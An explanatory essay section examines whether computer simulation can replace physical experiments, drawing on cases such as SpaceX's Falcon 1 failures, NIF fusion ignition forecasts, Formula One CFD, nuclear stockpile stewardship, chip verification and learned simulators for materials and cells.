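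Running a simulation many times to get a range of outcomes works for most engines, bridges, aircraft and power grids, because they have to survive a range of conditions and not one particular sequence of events. It works less well for rare disasters. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 runs, but a failure that happens once in a billion hours will almost certainly not appear. The computed range can also be wrong if the model's forecasts vary too little, or if nobody knows how much the starting conditions vary. Even a perfectly accurate range may not help with a decision that people can make only once. For example, a general who learns that an invasion has an even chance of success still doesn't know whether it will succeed.

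Feedback control is a second way around the problem, in which a device measures its own state while it runs and corrects errors before they grow. A one-metre rod balanced on its end is unstable rather than chaotic, but small errors grow by the same formula, with λ at about 3.8 per second. If the rod starts a thousandth of a degree off vertical, it leans by ten degrees after about two and a half seconds. Starting it a thousand times closer to vertical adds only 1.8 seconds. But if a robot hand measures the angle a hundred times a second, the error grows by only about 4% between measurements, and the hand can keep the rod upright indefinitely.

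In general, control can work if the device measures and corrects itself well within the predictability horizon. Rockets, chemical plants and walking robots depend on this. Their designers don't need a long forecast because the device collects the missing information as it runs. They still need to know roughly how the device will respond to a correction, and its sensors and motors must be fast enough. Some failures are too fast to correct, such as a turbine blade that snaps and leaves its disc before any controller can act.

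Designers can also avoid chaos. A digital chip reads any voltage near its upper level as a 1 and passes on a clean 1, so small errors shrink at each step and λ in the formula is negative. An AI could favour machines built on the same principle, with stiff parts, strong damping and few moving pieces. It would give up some performance, and some goals would remain out of reach. Jet engines, for example, burn fuel well partly because turbulence mixes it with air.

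The replies are weakest for inventions that act only once, beyond anyone's control, in surroundings that nobody has measured. Examples include a microbe released into the soil and a plan that depends on how a million strangers react. A new drug falls in between, because doctors can adjust the dose after a blood test but can't undo a severe allergic reaction to the first pill.

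## Missing effects, and fields that replaced tests with simulation

The fourth premise, that the model leaves out no effect that matters, fails when a simulation omits a relevant part of the body. A drug company can simulate how the liver breaks down a new pill, but if the model has no immune system, it will not predict a severe allergic reaction. Neither more computing power nor a better measurement of the patient's liver would help.

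### Lee's rocket argument

Timothy B. Lee, whose point about sloshing fuel came up with the six premises, builds a whole argument on it in Understanding AI. He imagines an AI that learns to design rockets by building and launching them in a simulated world. He picked rockets because, unlike an invasion, they seem possible to simulate accurately. The argument has four steps:

1. No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator has to leave things out.
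2. To know what they can safely leave out, its builders need to know how real rockets fail.
3. If they understand a failure well enough to simulate it, they could probably just avoid it in the prototype.
4. The dangerous failures are therefore the ones nobody has thought of, and the simulator's builders will overlook them just as the rocket's designers did.

Lee concludes that people must collect real data before they can build a realistic simulator, so an AI would have to launch physical rockets too. He expects AI to help engineers build better simulators, but doubts that practice in a simulator could take an AI far beyond human ability.

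The third step is the weakest. An engineer who knows that fuel sloshes still doesn't know how much it will slosh in a particular tank, or whether the steering will calm it or make it worse. SpaceX had this problem with the second flight of its first rocket, the Falcon 1, in March 2007. Its engineers had simulated the sloshing of liquid oxygen in the upper stage and concluded that the steering would damp it, so they left out the baffles (plates that calm the liquid). When the stages separated, the lower one bumped the upper one's engine nozzle, which the simulations had not included. The upper stage swung hard to get back on course, the oxygen began to slosh, and the stage rolled out of control before it reached orbit.

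That flight supports Lee's fourth step, although the engineers had considered the effect that destroyed the mission and had missed only what triggered it. Physical tests can miss things too. On the third flight, in August 2008, a new engine kept pushing weakly for a moment after it shut down, and the lower stage ran into the upper one. Ground tests had not revealed the push because the pressure of the leftover gas was lower than that of the air at sea level. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the fourth flight reached orbit eight weeks later.

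Defenders have two good replies to Lee. First, a simulator can produce effects that nobody listed. A program that solves the equations of fluid flow for a half-full, moving tank will show sloshing even if its programmer has never heard of it. The more of the rocket a simulator covers with basic equations, the fewer effects its builders have to foresee, though the computation required rises steeply. Second, many effects that surprise one team are already known to others. An AI that had read every published accident report would know of more ways for a rocket to fail than any design team does.

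Lee's argument therefore depends on how many important effects an AI would still miss after using both the basic equations and the records, and that number varies a great deal between fields.

### A fusion forecast that failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the world's most energetic laser to fuse hydrogen. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outer layer of a tiny capsule and drive the rest inwards, squeezing the hydrogen inside. At ignition, the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

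When NIF began operating in 2009, its supporters all but promised ignition, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Three years of experiments did not produce it. In July 2012, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the views of outside reviewers for the US Energy Department. The best simulation programs had predicted that the designs in use would ignite, or at least that fusion would noticeably heat the fuel. The reviewers blamed the simulations because the laser, capsules and measuring instruments had all worked very well.

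The programs were wrong about several things. To match the measurements, modellers had to correct the computed X-rays by an amount that changed during the shot and reached as much as 60%. Better data on how the capsule material behaves under pressure reduced the correction to about 20%. The fuel was supposed to move inwards at 370 kilometres per second, but above about 300 the capsule material mixed into it and the output fell sharply. The pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required.

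The simulation programs included X-rays and mixing but got their size wrong. The plastic film that held the capsule in place, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, was closer to a missing effect, because designers had expected it to matter little. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a 2016 analysis of one shot from March 2012. With a perfect capsule and perfectly even X-rays, the simulation gave 3.3×10¹⁶ neutrons, a measure of how much fusion took place. Adding only the film cut that number 15-fold, adding only the uneven X-rays cut it about 8-fold, and adding only the capsule's rough surface cut it 5-fold. A three-dimensional simulation with all of these gave 6.0×10¹⁴ neutrons, quite close to the measured 4.2×10¹⁴.

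At the time, *Workshop on the Science of Fusion Ignition on NIF* (2012) described some measurements as hints of "new, unanticipated physics". For the March shot, at least, ordinary physics explains nearly all the shortfall. This favours the defenders, because an AI with a big enough computer could in principle have simulated the capsule together with its film before anyone fired the laser. But people ran that simulation four years after the shot, when measurements had already shown them where to look.

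The failure also delayed the search for a better design. Crandall reported that the programs had become little help in choosing the next experiment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) pays for NIF and maintains American nuclear weapons. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), an NNSA official admitted that the whole schedule had been based on the assumption that the programs were a good guide.

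### A fusion forecast that came true

In August 2021, after years of changes to the capsule and the laser pulse, a 1.9-megajoule laser shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. Livermore then repeated the shot several times and got very different results, because tiny defects in the capsule and small differences in the laser pulse had large effects. The repeats were disappointing, but they provided valuable data for forecasting.

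Kustowski and colleagues built their forecast in four steps. They ran about 30,000 simulations of a capsule, varying eight inputs that are hard to observe, such as the amount of mixing and the lopsidedness of the X-rays. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the results, because the next step needed about a million runs, too many for the full simulation. With the network, they worked out which inputs would explain the measurements from the August shot and its repeats, which gave them a statistical picture of what tends to go wrong at NIF. Finally, they applied that picture to a new design with a thicker capsule and 8% more laser energy. This last step needed only a few dozen new simulations.

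According to LLNL, the team told the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot that the new design had a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the old one. Kustowski and colleagues put the chances at 48% and 7%. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15.

*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher probability, more than 70%, and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. But co-author Kelli Humbird said that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. The 50% figure therefore better reflects what the laboratory knew beforehand.

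A single success is weak evidence for a forecast of 50%, since it favours that forecast over one of 25% by only two to one. Humbird herself warned after the shot that one good prediction does not validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues add that later shots with the new design also matched the predictions, which is more persuasive. But the model's successes were on shots close to ones already fired. NIF fires only about ten full-scale shots a year with its standard fuel, so the data used to correct the simulations took a decade to collect.

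### A racing car designed without a wind tunnel

In 2010 the new Virgin team entered Formula One with a car that its technical director, Nick Wirth, had designed using only computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing air. Its rivals used both CFD and wind tunnels. Wirth argued in Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* that CFD was cheaper and better. A wind-tunnel model of a front wing cost about £15,000, and the top teams tested hundreds. The largest models allowed, at 60% of full size, left no room for a second car in front, so teams could not easily study how a car behaves in another's turbulent wake. Pat Symonds, a former technical head of the Renault team, thought wind tunnels were still more accurate for turbulent flow.

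Virgin finished last of the 12 teams. Its most embarrassing mistake was making the fuel tank too small for the races that used the most fuel, because the fuel's density was not quite what the team had expected (*Virgin Racing*, 2011). Neither an airflow simulation nor a wind tunnel could have revealed this problem. The team had to build a chassis 135 millimetres longer, which delayed its planned improvements. The hydraulics and the differential (the gears that let the rear wheels turn at different speeds) also kept failing.

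The 2010 results therefore show little about whether CFD can replace wind tunnels. Virgin had 45 million euros, far less than the leading teams, and its car was at times the fastest of the three new teams' cars. Pitpass doubted in *CFD Clearly It Wasnt Wirth It* that a wind tunnel would have made much difference. The second season is somewhat stronger evidence against Wirth's method, because the team had had a year to correct its mistakes, yet its cars never started higher than the tenth row in that season's first six races. In June 2011 the team dismissed Wirth and was expected to add wind tunnel tests, according to Autosport's *Virgin parts company with Wirth*.

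Wirth had good reasons for his confidence in CFD. On his 2008 sports car, the wind tunnel had shown no great benefit from one new part, but CFD predicted a large improvement, and the drivers felt it at once. Wirth called the move to Formula One a "monumental task", though, and four years of work on racing cars with covered wheels may have been a poor guide to Formula One cars, whose exposed wheels churn up the air.

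The argument continued after he left. Christian Horner, then head of the Red Bull team, supported a proposal to drop wind tunnels by 2030, and pointed out in Autosport that the Valkyrie, a very fast road car, was developed without one. Laurent Rossi of the Alpine team told Speedcafe that CFD was not yet reliable enough. The June 2026 rules from Formula One's governing body (FIA, 2026) still restrict the use of both wind tunnels and CFD during the teams' summer and winter breaks. Part of the explanation is that road cars can tolerate larger prediction errors. A road car half a per cent slower than predicted is still very fast, but on a 90-second lap half a per cent is 0.45 seconds, enough to cost a racing team several places.

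### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have assessed the stockpile every year and have not asked for another explosive test. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes how the agency intends to continue without explosive tests. This is probably the most important case of simulation replacing a full-scale test, and the simulations depend on a very large amount of physical evidence.

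Most of that evidence comes from the 1,054 nuclear tests that the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. One of them, Castle Bravo, produced the kind of surprise Lee describes. Designers expected the bomb, tested in March 1954, to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and made a great deal of extra tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

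A perfect calculation that treated lithium-7 as inert would still have predicted the wrong size for the explosion. Designers needed an experiment to discover the missing effect, but they could have done it without exploding a bomb, by firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 in a laboratory.

The weapons laboratories now rely heavily on experiments like that. In Nevada they use ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium in amounts and shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They X-ray imploding mock weapons made with other metals. They also take apart some of the weapons the armed forces return, looking for cracks and corrosion, and flight-test bombs without their nuclear material. NIF's main purpose is to produce extreme temperatures and pressures for checking the weapons simulations.

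Replacing nuclear test explosions did not save much money or do away with laboratories. NNSA spent about $19 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024. Most of it paid for maintaining and rebuilding weapons and factories, but roughly $3 billion went to the research and engineering behind the yearly assessments. NIF cost $3.5 billion to build, and El Capitan, the supercomputer that Livermore uses for weapons simulations, cost about $600 million.

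The fusion failure of 2012 is a useful comparison because the same laboratory develops programs that simulate nuclear weapons. Christopher Deeney, the NNSA official who admitted that the fusion programs had been a poor guide, told Physics Today that he was not worried about the stockpile. His agency could tie its weapons simulations to the large number of past nuclear tests, but nobody had ever ignited a capsule at NIF. The yearly assessments are also easier, because the laboratories predict whether an old device still works as its materials age and factories replace its parts, rather than whether a new one will work. The laboratories can widen the safety margin too, for example by replacing a weapon's tritium more often.

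It's hard to say how accurate the assessments are, because nobody since 1992 has run the explosion that would reveal a serious error in the simulations of a whole weapon. No such error has been found in that time. Experiments on parts would expose many errors, but not every error in how the parts interact.

### The dispute over new nuclear tests

In 2024 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Donald Trump, wrote that the United States must test new nuclear weapons in the real world. Nominees to run NNSA disagreed the next year. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that one of them, Vice Admiral Scott Pappano, told senators he would not advocate testing because the country already has so much data.

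Then, in October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that these would test a weapon's other parts, without a nuclear explosion, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, State Department official Christopher Yeaw went further, saying the United States was ready to match the small nuclear tests it accuses China and Russia of secretly conducting. But *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) also reported that the organization that monitors such tests had detected nothing like one in China. Its sensors can miss explosions smaller than 500 tonnes of TNT.

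In March another official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026). Wright said in May that the country did not need explosive tests, though he acknowledged that the president could choose to hold them (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). In the autumn, officials described a large explosion about 300 metres under Nevada. To help the United States detect hidden nuclear tests, it used conventional explosives in a cavity that muffled the shock (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

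The dispute is mostly about keeping up with rivals, and few of these officials claimed that the simulations had failed. O'Brien's demand has the strongest technical basis, because a new design would be further from the old test data. Opponents of testing interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that renewed American tests would lead other countries to test and catch up. Their warning also fits the technical evidence. China has carried out 45 nuclear tests, so each new one would add proportionally much more to its data than an American test would add to America's.

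### Chips that fail after trillions of simulated steps

Digital chips should be the easiest machines to simulate. Designers build them from parts that pass on only clean ones and zeros, so simulating a chip's logic requires no approximate physics. Logic errors are also expensive and slow to fix after manufacture, because the factory may need new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and several months to make another batch. Companies therefore simulate chips more thoroughly than almost anything else. In April, Siemens (2026) announced that Nvidia could now run trillions of a design's clock cycles within days, on special hardware, before manufacturing the first chip.

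Yet the first manufactured version of a chip usually needs changes before it can go into production. In a 2026 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported "first-silicon success", meaning that no changes were needed, down from 14.4% in 2024 (Siemens, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026). The survey included 320 people on such projects, many of them working on processors and AI chips. The figure was often around 30% in surveys before 2024, but the organizers have since changed how they recruit participants, so part of the decline may not be real. Siemens sells software for checking chips and benefits if customers worry about flaws.

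Even trillions of cycles are a small sample of what a chip can do. Adding two 64-bit numbers is one of a processor's simplest tasks, yet it has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3×10³⁸. A chip running at 3 billion cycles per second completes a trillion cycles in less than six minutes, and customers will use it for years, with programs that nobody has written yet.

Mathematical proof can cover all the cases at once. After Intel spent $475 million in 1994 replacing Pentium processors that sometimes divided wrongly, chip makers began to use computer-checked proofs for their arithmetic circuits. A better AI could do very well at this task without physical experiments. But a proof shows only that the chip does what its specification requires. If nobody specified what should happen when the chip overheats while two programs compete for memory, the proof doesn't cover that case.

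Gaps like that seem to be a growing part of the problem. Logic errors still cause many of the repeat production runs, but respondents also blamed firmware (the software built into a device), security, power and timing. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct and every check succeeds, but the product fails when its parts interact under real working conditions. The survey does not establish what caused the decline, and AI tools have not reversed it so far. According to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants use these tools beyond trials, but only 9.0% said AI was broadly integrated into the whole checking process.

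A 5% success rate is discouraging for the strong claim, which allows no experiments. The weak claim has much better support. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and its designers could not get it working in a reasonable number of attempts without simulation. With simulation, they usually need only a few production runs, and the early chips often work well enough for engineers to find the remaining faults.

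### What regulators accept

Vehicle regulators accept simulation for some tests, usually after a physical test has shown that the simulator works. United Nations Regulation 66, which covers the strength of a bus's body in a rollover, lets a manufacturer simulate the rollover if it has first validated the simulation with physical tests. Regulation 140, on the electronic systems that stop cars from skidding, lets a manufacturer test one car physically and use simulation for other versions of the same model. European approval of new cars still requires physical frontal and side crash tests.

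In the United States, by contrast, the law lets manufacturers declare that their cars meet the safety standards, and they may rely on simulation if they use reasonable care. But the government buys cars and crashes them to check, so a manufacturer with a poor simulator risks a recall. In 2024, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, began asking manufacturers for simulated side crashes alongside physical ones. This lets it consider more kinds of crash than it could afford to stage.

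Sandia National Laboratories also did real tests first, with a new truck for transporting American nuclear weapons. In the second and last full-scale crash test, engineers used rockets to drive a prototype carrying mock weapons into a barrier. They will use the data to build a simulator for many other kinds of crash (Gayoung Lee, *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes*, August 2026).

Medicine has moved more slowly, with a few exceptions. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. It contained 300 virtual patients whose differences reflected measurements of real people. A pump program that passed could go straight to a small human trial. The developers already knew what insulin does, and doctors could watch a volunteer's blood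 sugar and step in if it fell.

Simulation can also fill gaps between human studies. Ibrutinib, a cancer drug approved in 2013, reaches much higher levels in the blood if the patient also takes a drug that blocks the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down. The manufacturer measured this effect in volunteers with a strong blocker, then used a simulation to estimate the effect of weaker ones. The FDA accepted the results for the drug's label. An international guideline, ICH M7, lets companies predict from chemical structure whether a trace impurity in a medicine is likely to damage DNA. If two different kinds of program find no warning sign, the company does not have to run the usual test on bacteria. An OECD guideline from 2021 combines computer predictions with laboratory tests to identify chemicals that cause skin allergies, which used to require tests on mice.

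In December 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before giving them to people, and listed computer models among the alternatives. The FDA announced in 2025 that it would start reducing animal tests, beginning with antibody drugs. But the agency can still reject a simulation it finds unconvincing, and no simulator yet covers everything a new drug might do in the body.

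Animal tests also miss some effects. In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times larger. Certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule that the antibody acts on. A simulator might therefore replace an animal test if it predicts effects in people at least as accurately as the test does, even if it isn't very accurate.

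### When substitution worked

Engineers and regulators have successfully replaced full-scale tests with simulation when the new design was close to ones already tested. This was true of old warheads, variants of an approved car and the weaker enzyme blockers, but not of the first NIF capsules. In the successful cases, people had also measured how the materials and parts behave in separate experiments, and had compared the simulator with enough real results to know how large its errors were. Where they were less sure, they usually ran a physical test before an error could do serious harm, such as a first batch of chips or a small trial with doctors present. The yearly weapons assessments have no such test, and the United States compensates with its huge record of past tests and its experiments on parts.

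A more intelligent system could make better use of each of these. It could search old records for forgotten failures, and it could choose small experiments like the missing one on lithium-7. But it would still need some way to estimate how often its simulator misses an important effect, and the obvious way is to count surprises. Suppose that engineers have built *n* different designs after simulating them, and none of them has held a surprise. If each design has a chance *p* of holding one, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly

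3/*n*.

After 20 designs without a surprise, the chance that the next one holds a surprise could still be about 14%. (For small *n*, the exact bound is slightly below 3/*n*.) The engineers would need about 3,000 clean results to lower the bound to one in a thousand. The rule also assumes that the next design resembles the earlier ones. For a kind of device that nobody has built, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound, so an AI would have to build a few or show that the device consists entirely of parts and interactions that people have already tested.

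## Learned simulators for materials, cells and robots

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts results instead of solving equations for them. It is trained on measurements, or on simulations that need more computing than it does. Examples include Google DeepMind's weather models and the network that Livermore's fusion team used for about a million runs when it could run only 30,000 full simulations. Researchers have built similar networks for crystals, living cells and robots. These subjects are close to the fields in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many experiments.

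### What a network gets from its examples

Suppose engineers want a learned simulator for turbine blades. They run a full simulation for 5,000 blade shapes and record the hottest temperature of each. The network turns a shape *x* into a predicted temperature *f*(*x*) by way of many adjustable numbers. A training program changes those numbers little by little to reduce the total squared error on the examples,

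Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the temperature that the full simulation gave for shape xᵢ. After that, the network can estimate the temperature of a new shape without solving any equations for gas or heat.

If each full simulation takes ten hours, the 5,000 training examples take 50,000 hours of computing. The trained network then needs perhaps a second per shape. An AI comparing a million shapes would save 99.5% of the computing by using the network, but one comparing only 1,000 would use less computing by simulating them all in full, which would take 10,000 hours.

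The error of such a prediction has two parts:

prediction − reality = (prediction − full simulation) + (full simulation − reality).

Training reduces only the first part. If the full simulation leaves out desert sand, so does the network. Training on measurements avoids this problem but requires someone to make them.

How large the first part is depends on how close a new case lies to the examples. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, give a standard bound, which they apply to predictions about genes. Suppose that the outcomes of two cases never differ by more than *L* times the distance between the cases. Someone who predicts a new case by copying the nearest example, at a distance δ, then has an average squared error of at most

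L²δ² + v,

where *v* is the noise in the example. Even with perfect examples, no method can guarantee a worst-case error below *L*δ if that limit is all anyone knows.

Ten thousand more ordinary blades therefore do little to improve a prediction about an unusual one, because the nearest example is still as far away. A more capable AI could make *L* smaller by describing the cases better. For example, blades with nearly the same wall thickness and cooling holes usually have similar temperatures, whereas blades with neighbouring serial numbers can have very different ones. The AI could also build in known physics, so that the network has less to learn.

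Saving computing is different from saving experiments. Suppose that a share *p*₀ of the candidates that experts would pick turn out to work, and a share *p*₁ of those that a simulator picks. Finding one that works takes 1/*p*₀ tests on average without the simulator and 1/*p*₁ with it, so

share of tests saved = 1 − p₀/p₁.

A simulator that raises the success rate from 5% to 20% saves three quarters of the tests. Developers rarely publish both figures.

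### A learned part of density functional theory

Skala, the functional that Luise and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has much of the physics built in. The equations of DFT already give most of a molecule's energy, so Skala supplies only the smaller unknown part, the exchange–correlation energy. Its network has just 385,217 adjustable numbers.

Skala learned from about 400,000 energy differences, such as the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms. Most come from new calculations at the level of coupled cluster theory, which agree with experiments to about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Training had two stages because a DFT program works in a loop, guessing the electron density, computing the energy, and improving the guess until it stops changing. An untrained functional would make this loop go wrong, so Luise and colleagues first trained Skala on fixed densities from an older functional,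 then briefly on densities that Skala itself had produced.

Skala's error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole was measured on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical test problems. The best conventional functional in the comparison had an error of 3.2. It belongs to a more elaborate class of functionals. The two functionals from that class that Luise and colleagues timed took three to six times as long as Skala for the step being timed. On a graphics chip, Skala's time was within 30% of a much simpler functional's.

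The score gives more weight to errors in sets where the energies are small, so it is not the typical error for a reaction. On the largest set of reaction barriers, Skala's unweighted average error is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, enough to change a predicted rate about 20-fold at room temperature. On a smaller set of ten varied barriers, the average error is 0.53, well within chemical accuracy.

Skala is less accurate on molecules unlike those in its training data. Luise and colleagues also tested its predictions of the energy needed to break up 200 small molecules. The average error was 0.92 for 183 of them. The other 17 have strongly interacting electrons, and the training data included nothing like them. The average error for all 200 was 1.23, which implies an average of about 4.6 for those 17.

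Some gaps in training data are easy to fill. When Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on molecules in their resting shapes and along reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than much simpler functionals. After they computed about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules and added them to the training data, Skala predicted shapes as well as the best functionals or better.

This is encouraging for the defenders, because an AI could produce such examples in a data centre without a laboratory. But the most valuable examples are the hardest to compute. Luise and colleagues write that accurate data for strongly interacting electrons will require scientific advances, and computing the energy of the FeMo-co cluster alone took 2.8 million processor-core hours.

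Skala was trained only on molecules and single atoms, so crystals are a further test. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, applied it to crystals without retraining it. For 13 forms of ice, its energies differed from those of a very accurate type of calculation by only about 0.3 kilocalories per mole on average. For 15 other materials, its band gaps were off by 0.43 electronvolts on average. That is about as good as functionals that require more computation, but a shift half that size would turn a blue LED blue-green. In a separate set of crystals, Skala also placed the atoms systematically too close together. This pattern is consistent with what Skala was trained on, because ice consists of separate molecules, while the electrons in many other crystals spread throughout the material.

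So far Skala has replaced more demanding calculations. Luise and colleagues don't report what share of laboratory tests it has saved.

### Learned forces and measured minerals

Molecular dynamics needs the force on every atom at every step, and DFT is too slow to supply it for long runs. A learned force field is a network trained on DFT results that gives similar forces in a tiny fraction of the time. "Universal" force fields are supposed to work for almost any combination of elements.

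Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025), in *UniFFBench*, compared six of them with measurements on about 1,500 minerals. Each simulation started from a mineral's measured structure and let the atoms move for 50 trillionths of a second at a realistic temperature and pressure. Two of the six models failed on more than 85% of the minerals, because either the simulation broke down or the result was off by more than 100%. Two others finished every run. The four best had average density errors of roughly 10% or less, but practical use requires errors of no more than 2 to 3%. Two newer models with far more training data were still off by 5.3% and 6.9%.

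Stiffness was harder to predict. On 100 minerals, most of the stable models had errors of 20 to 25% for resistance to stretching or squeezing along one axis, and up to about 45% for other kinds of stiffness, such as resistance to shear. Orb, one of the two models that had finished every run, was off by more than 80%.

A simple calculation shows how a network can be right about energy and wrong about stiffness. When someone stretches a crystal by a small amount *x*, its energy rises by ½*kx*², where *k* is the stiffness. Suppose the network adds a slight ripple to that curve, *a* cos(*qx*). Its energy is never wrong by more than *a*, but the stiffness it predicts at *x* = 0 is the curvature there,

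k − aq².

Making the ripple half as wide doubles *q*. That quadruples the error in stiffness without changing the largest error in energy.

Mannan and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading these models is circular, because developers train a network on DFT results and then score it against other DFT results. The score covers only the first part of the error and leaves out the gap between DFT and reality. Models' scores on a standard test of this kind had little relation to how well they matched the measured minerals.

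DFT's errors explain only some of the shortfall, though. On ten minerals for which DFT results were available, the learned models missed the density by 5.2% on average and DFT by 2.5%. For the shear stiffness of calcite, the main mineral in limestone, the error was 189% for the learned models and 2% for DFT. The usual tests mostly cover energies and forces in frozen arrangements of atoms, and a network can do well on those while getting the density of a warm crystal wrong. Developers could fix part of the shortfall by testing more quantities against DFT, without any new measurements.

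The errors again depended on the training examples. The data set behind most of the models consists largely of oxides, and all the models predicted the lengths of bonds with oxygen well. Errors were larger for pairs of elements that seldom occur in the data, and also for some common pairs of metals. The errors for these metals arose because the data set includes a correction for certain metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present, so the network had to fit two inconsistent sets of energies. A self-improving AI could find and repair an inconsistency like that without a real experiment.

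Mannan and colleagues also found that the simulations failed without clear warning, since a run could become unstable even when its initial errors in energy and force were small. The lack of warning may be worse than a large average error for someone deciding whether to skip a laboratory test, because an unreliable model is still useful if its user knows when to distrust it.

To address that problem, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained five networks on five versions of DFT, which make different mistakes. They then looked for the mixture of the five that best matched measurements on 222 molecules and 44 solids, and for the range of mixtures that would account for the remaining errors. They compute each new prediction with the best mixture and with several others from that range. If the answers are far apart, the prediction is doubtful.

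They tested the method on 21 liquids, including water, molten salt and molten iron, although they had calibrated it only on molecules and solids. They left arsenic out of the density comparison because three of the five networks failed on it. The estimated uncertainty was generally small where the predicted density was accurate and large where it was off by 10% or more. The best mixture was no more accurate than the best single network, with an average error of 0.30 grams per cubic centimetre, or about 4% of the density of molten iron, so the benefit was knowing which predictions to trust. An engineer who can tolerate a 5% error could skip measuring the liquids with a small estimated uncertainty.

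The method can miss errors shared by all five versions of DFT in the mixture. Each version is a close relative or a corrected copy of at least one other, and if all five leave out the same effect, their answers will agree and still be wrong. Kellner and colleagues suggest adding more varied versions and more measurements. Neither they nor Mannan and colleagues estimate how many laboratory tests learned force fields have saved.

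### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists have no equivalent of the Schrödinger equation to solve for a cell, so a "virtual cell" has to learn almost everything from data. A common task is to predict the effect of changing a gene's activity. In the laboratory, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in many cells, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs. No laboratory can test all these pairs, so even a moderately good simulator would be valuable.

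*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of which had been pretrained on data from large collections of cells. In one data set, researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the remaining pairs. Adding together the effects of the two individual genes gave more accurate predictions than any of the models, even though this method used no data on pairs.

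Adding the individual effects gives the wrong answer for some pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. Biologists most need a simulator for these cases, but no model was better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change. For single genes whose changes were not in the training data, no model consistently beat predicting the average response to the genes in that data.

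A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell made the best predictions. Data on undisturbed cells, which the large models had in abundance, helped much less. Such data show which genes tend to be active together, but often not which gene affects which. The study covered only four data sets, all from cancer cells. Still, it suggests that a virtual cell needs data from many interventions, which someone has to carry out.

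Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, ran a public contest with new data on 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models improved at telling the effects of different genes apart and at finding which genes respond, but almost all were worse than a simple baseline at predicting the size of the changes. The winning team had added plain statistics, such as how often each gene responds, to its network.

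Some of the models' apparent skill may also come from how they are scored. Many different changes to a cell set off a similar general response, so a model can score well by predicting that response every time. Huang and colleagues therefore measured only the improvement over the average response. They tested how well fairly simple learning methods, not the largest networks, predicted whether the 100 most affected genes would become more or less active. In one type of cell, the best method was right 2.3 percentage points more often than the average response. In another it was no better, and a third data set was too small to tell. The gain depended on whether the training data contained genes similar to the new one.

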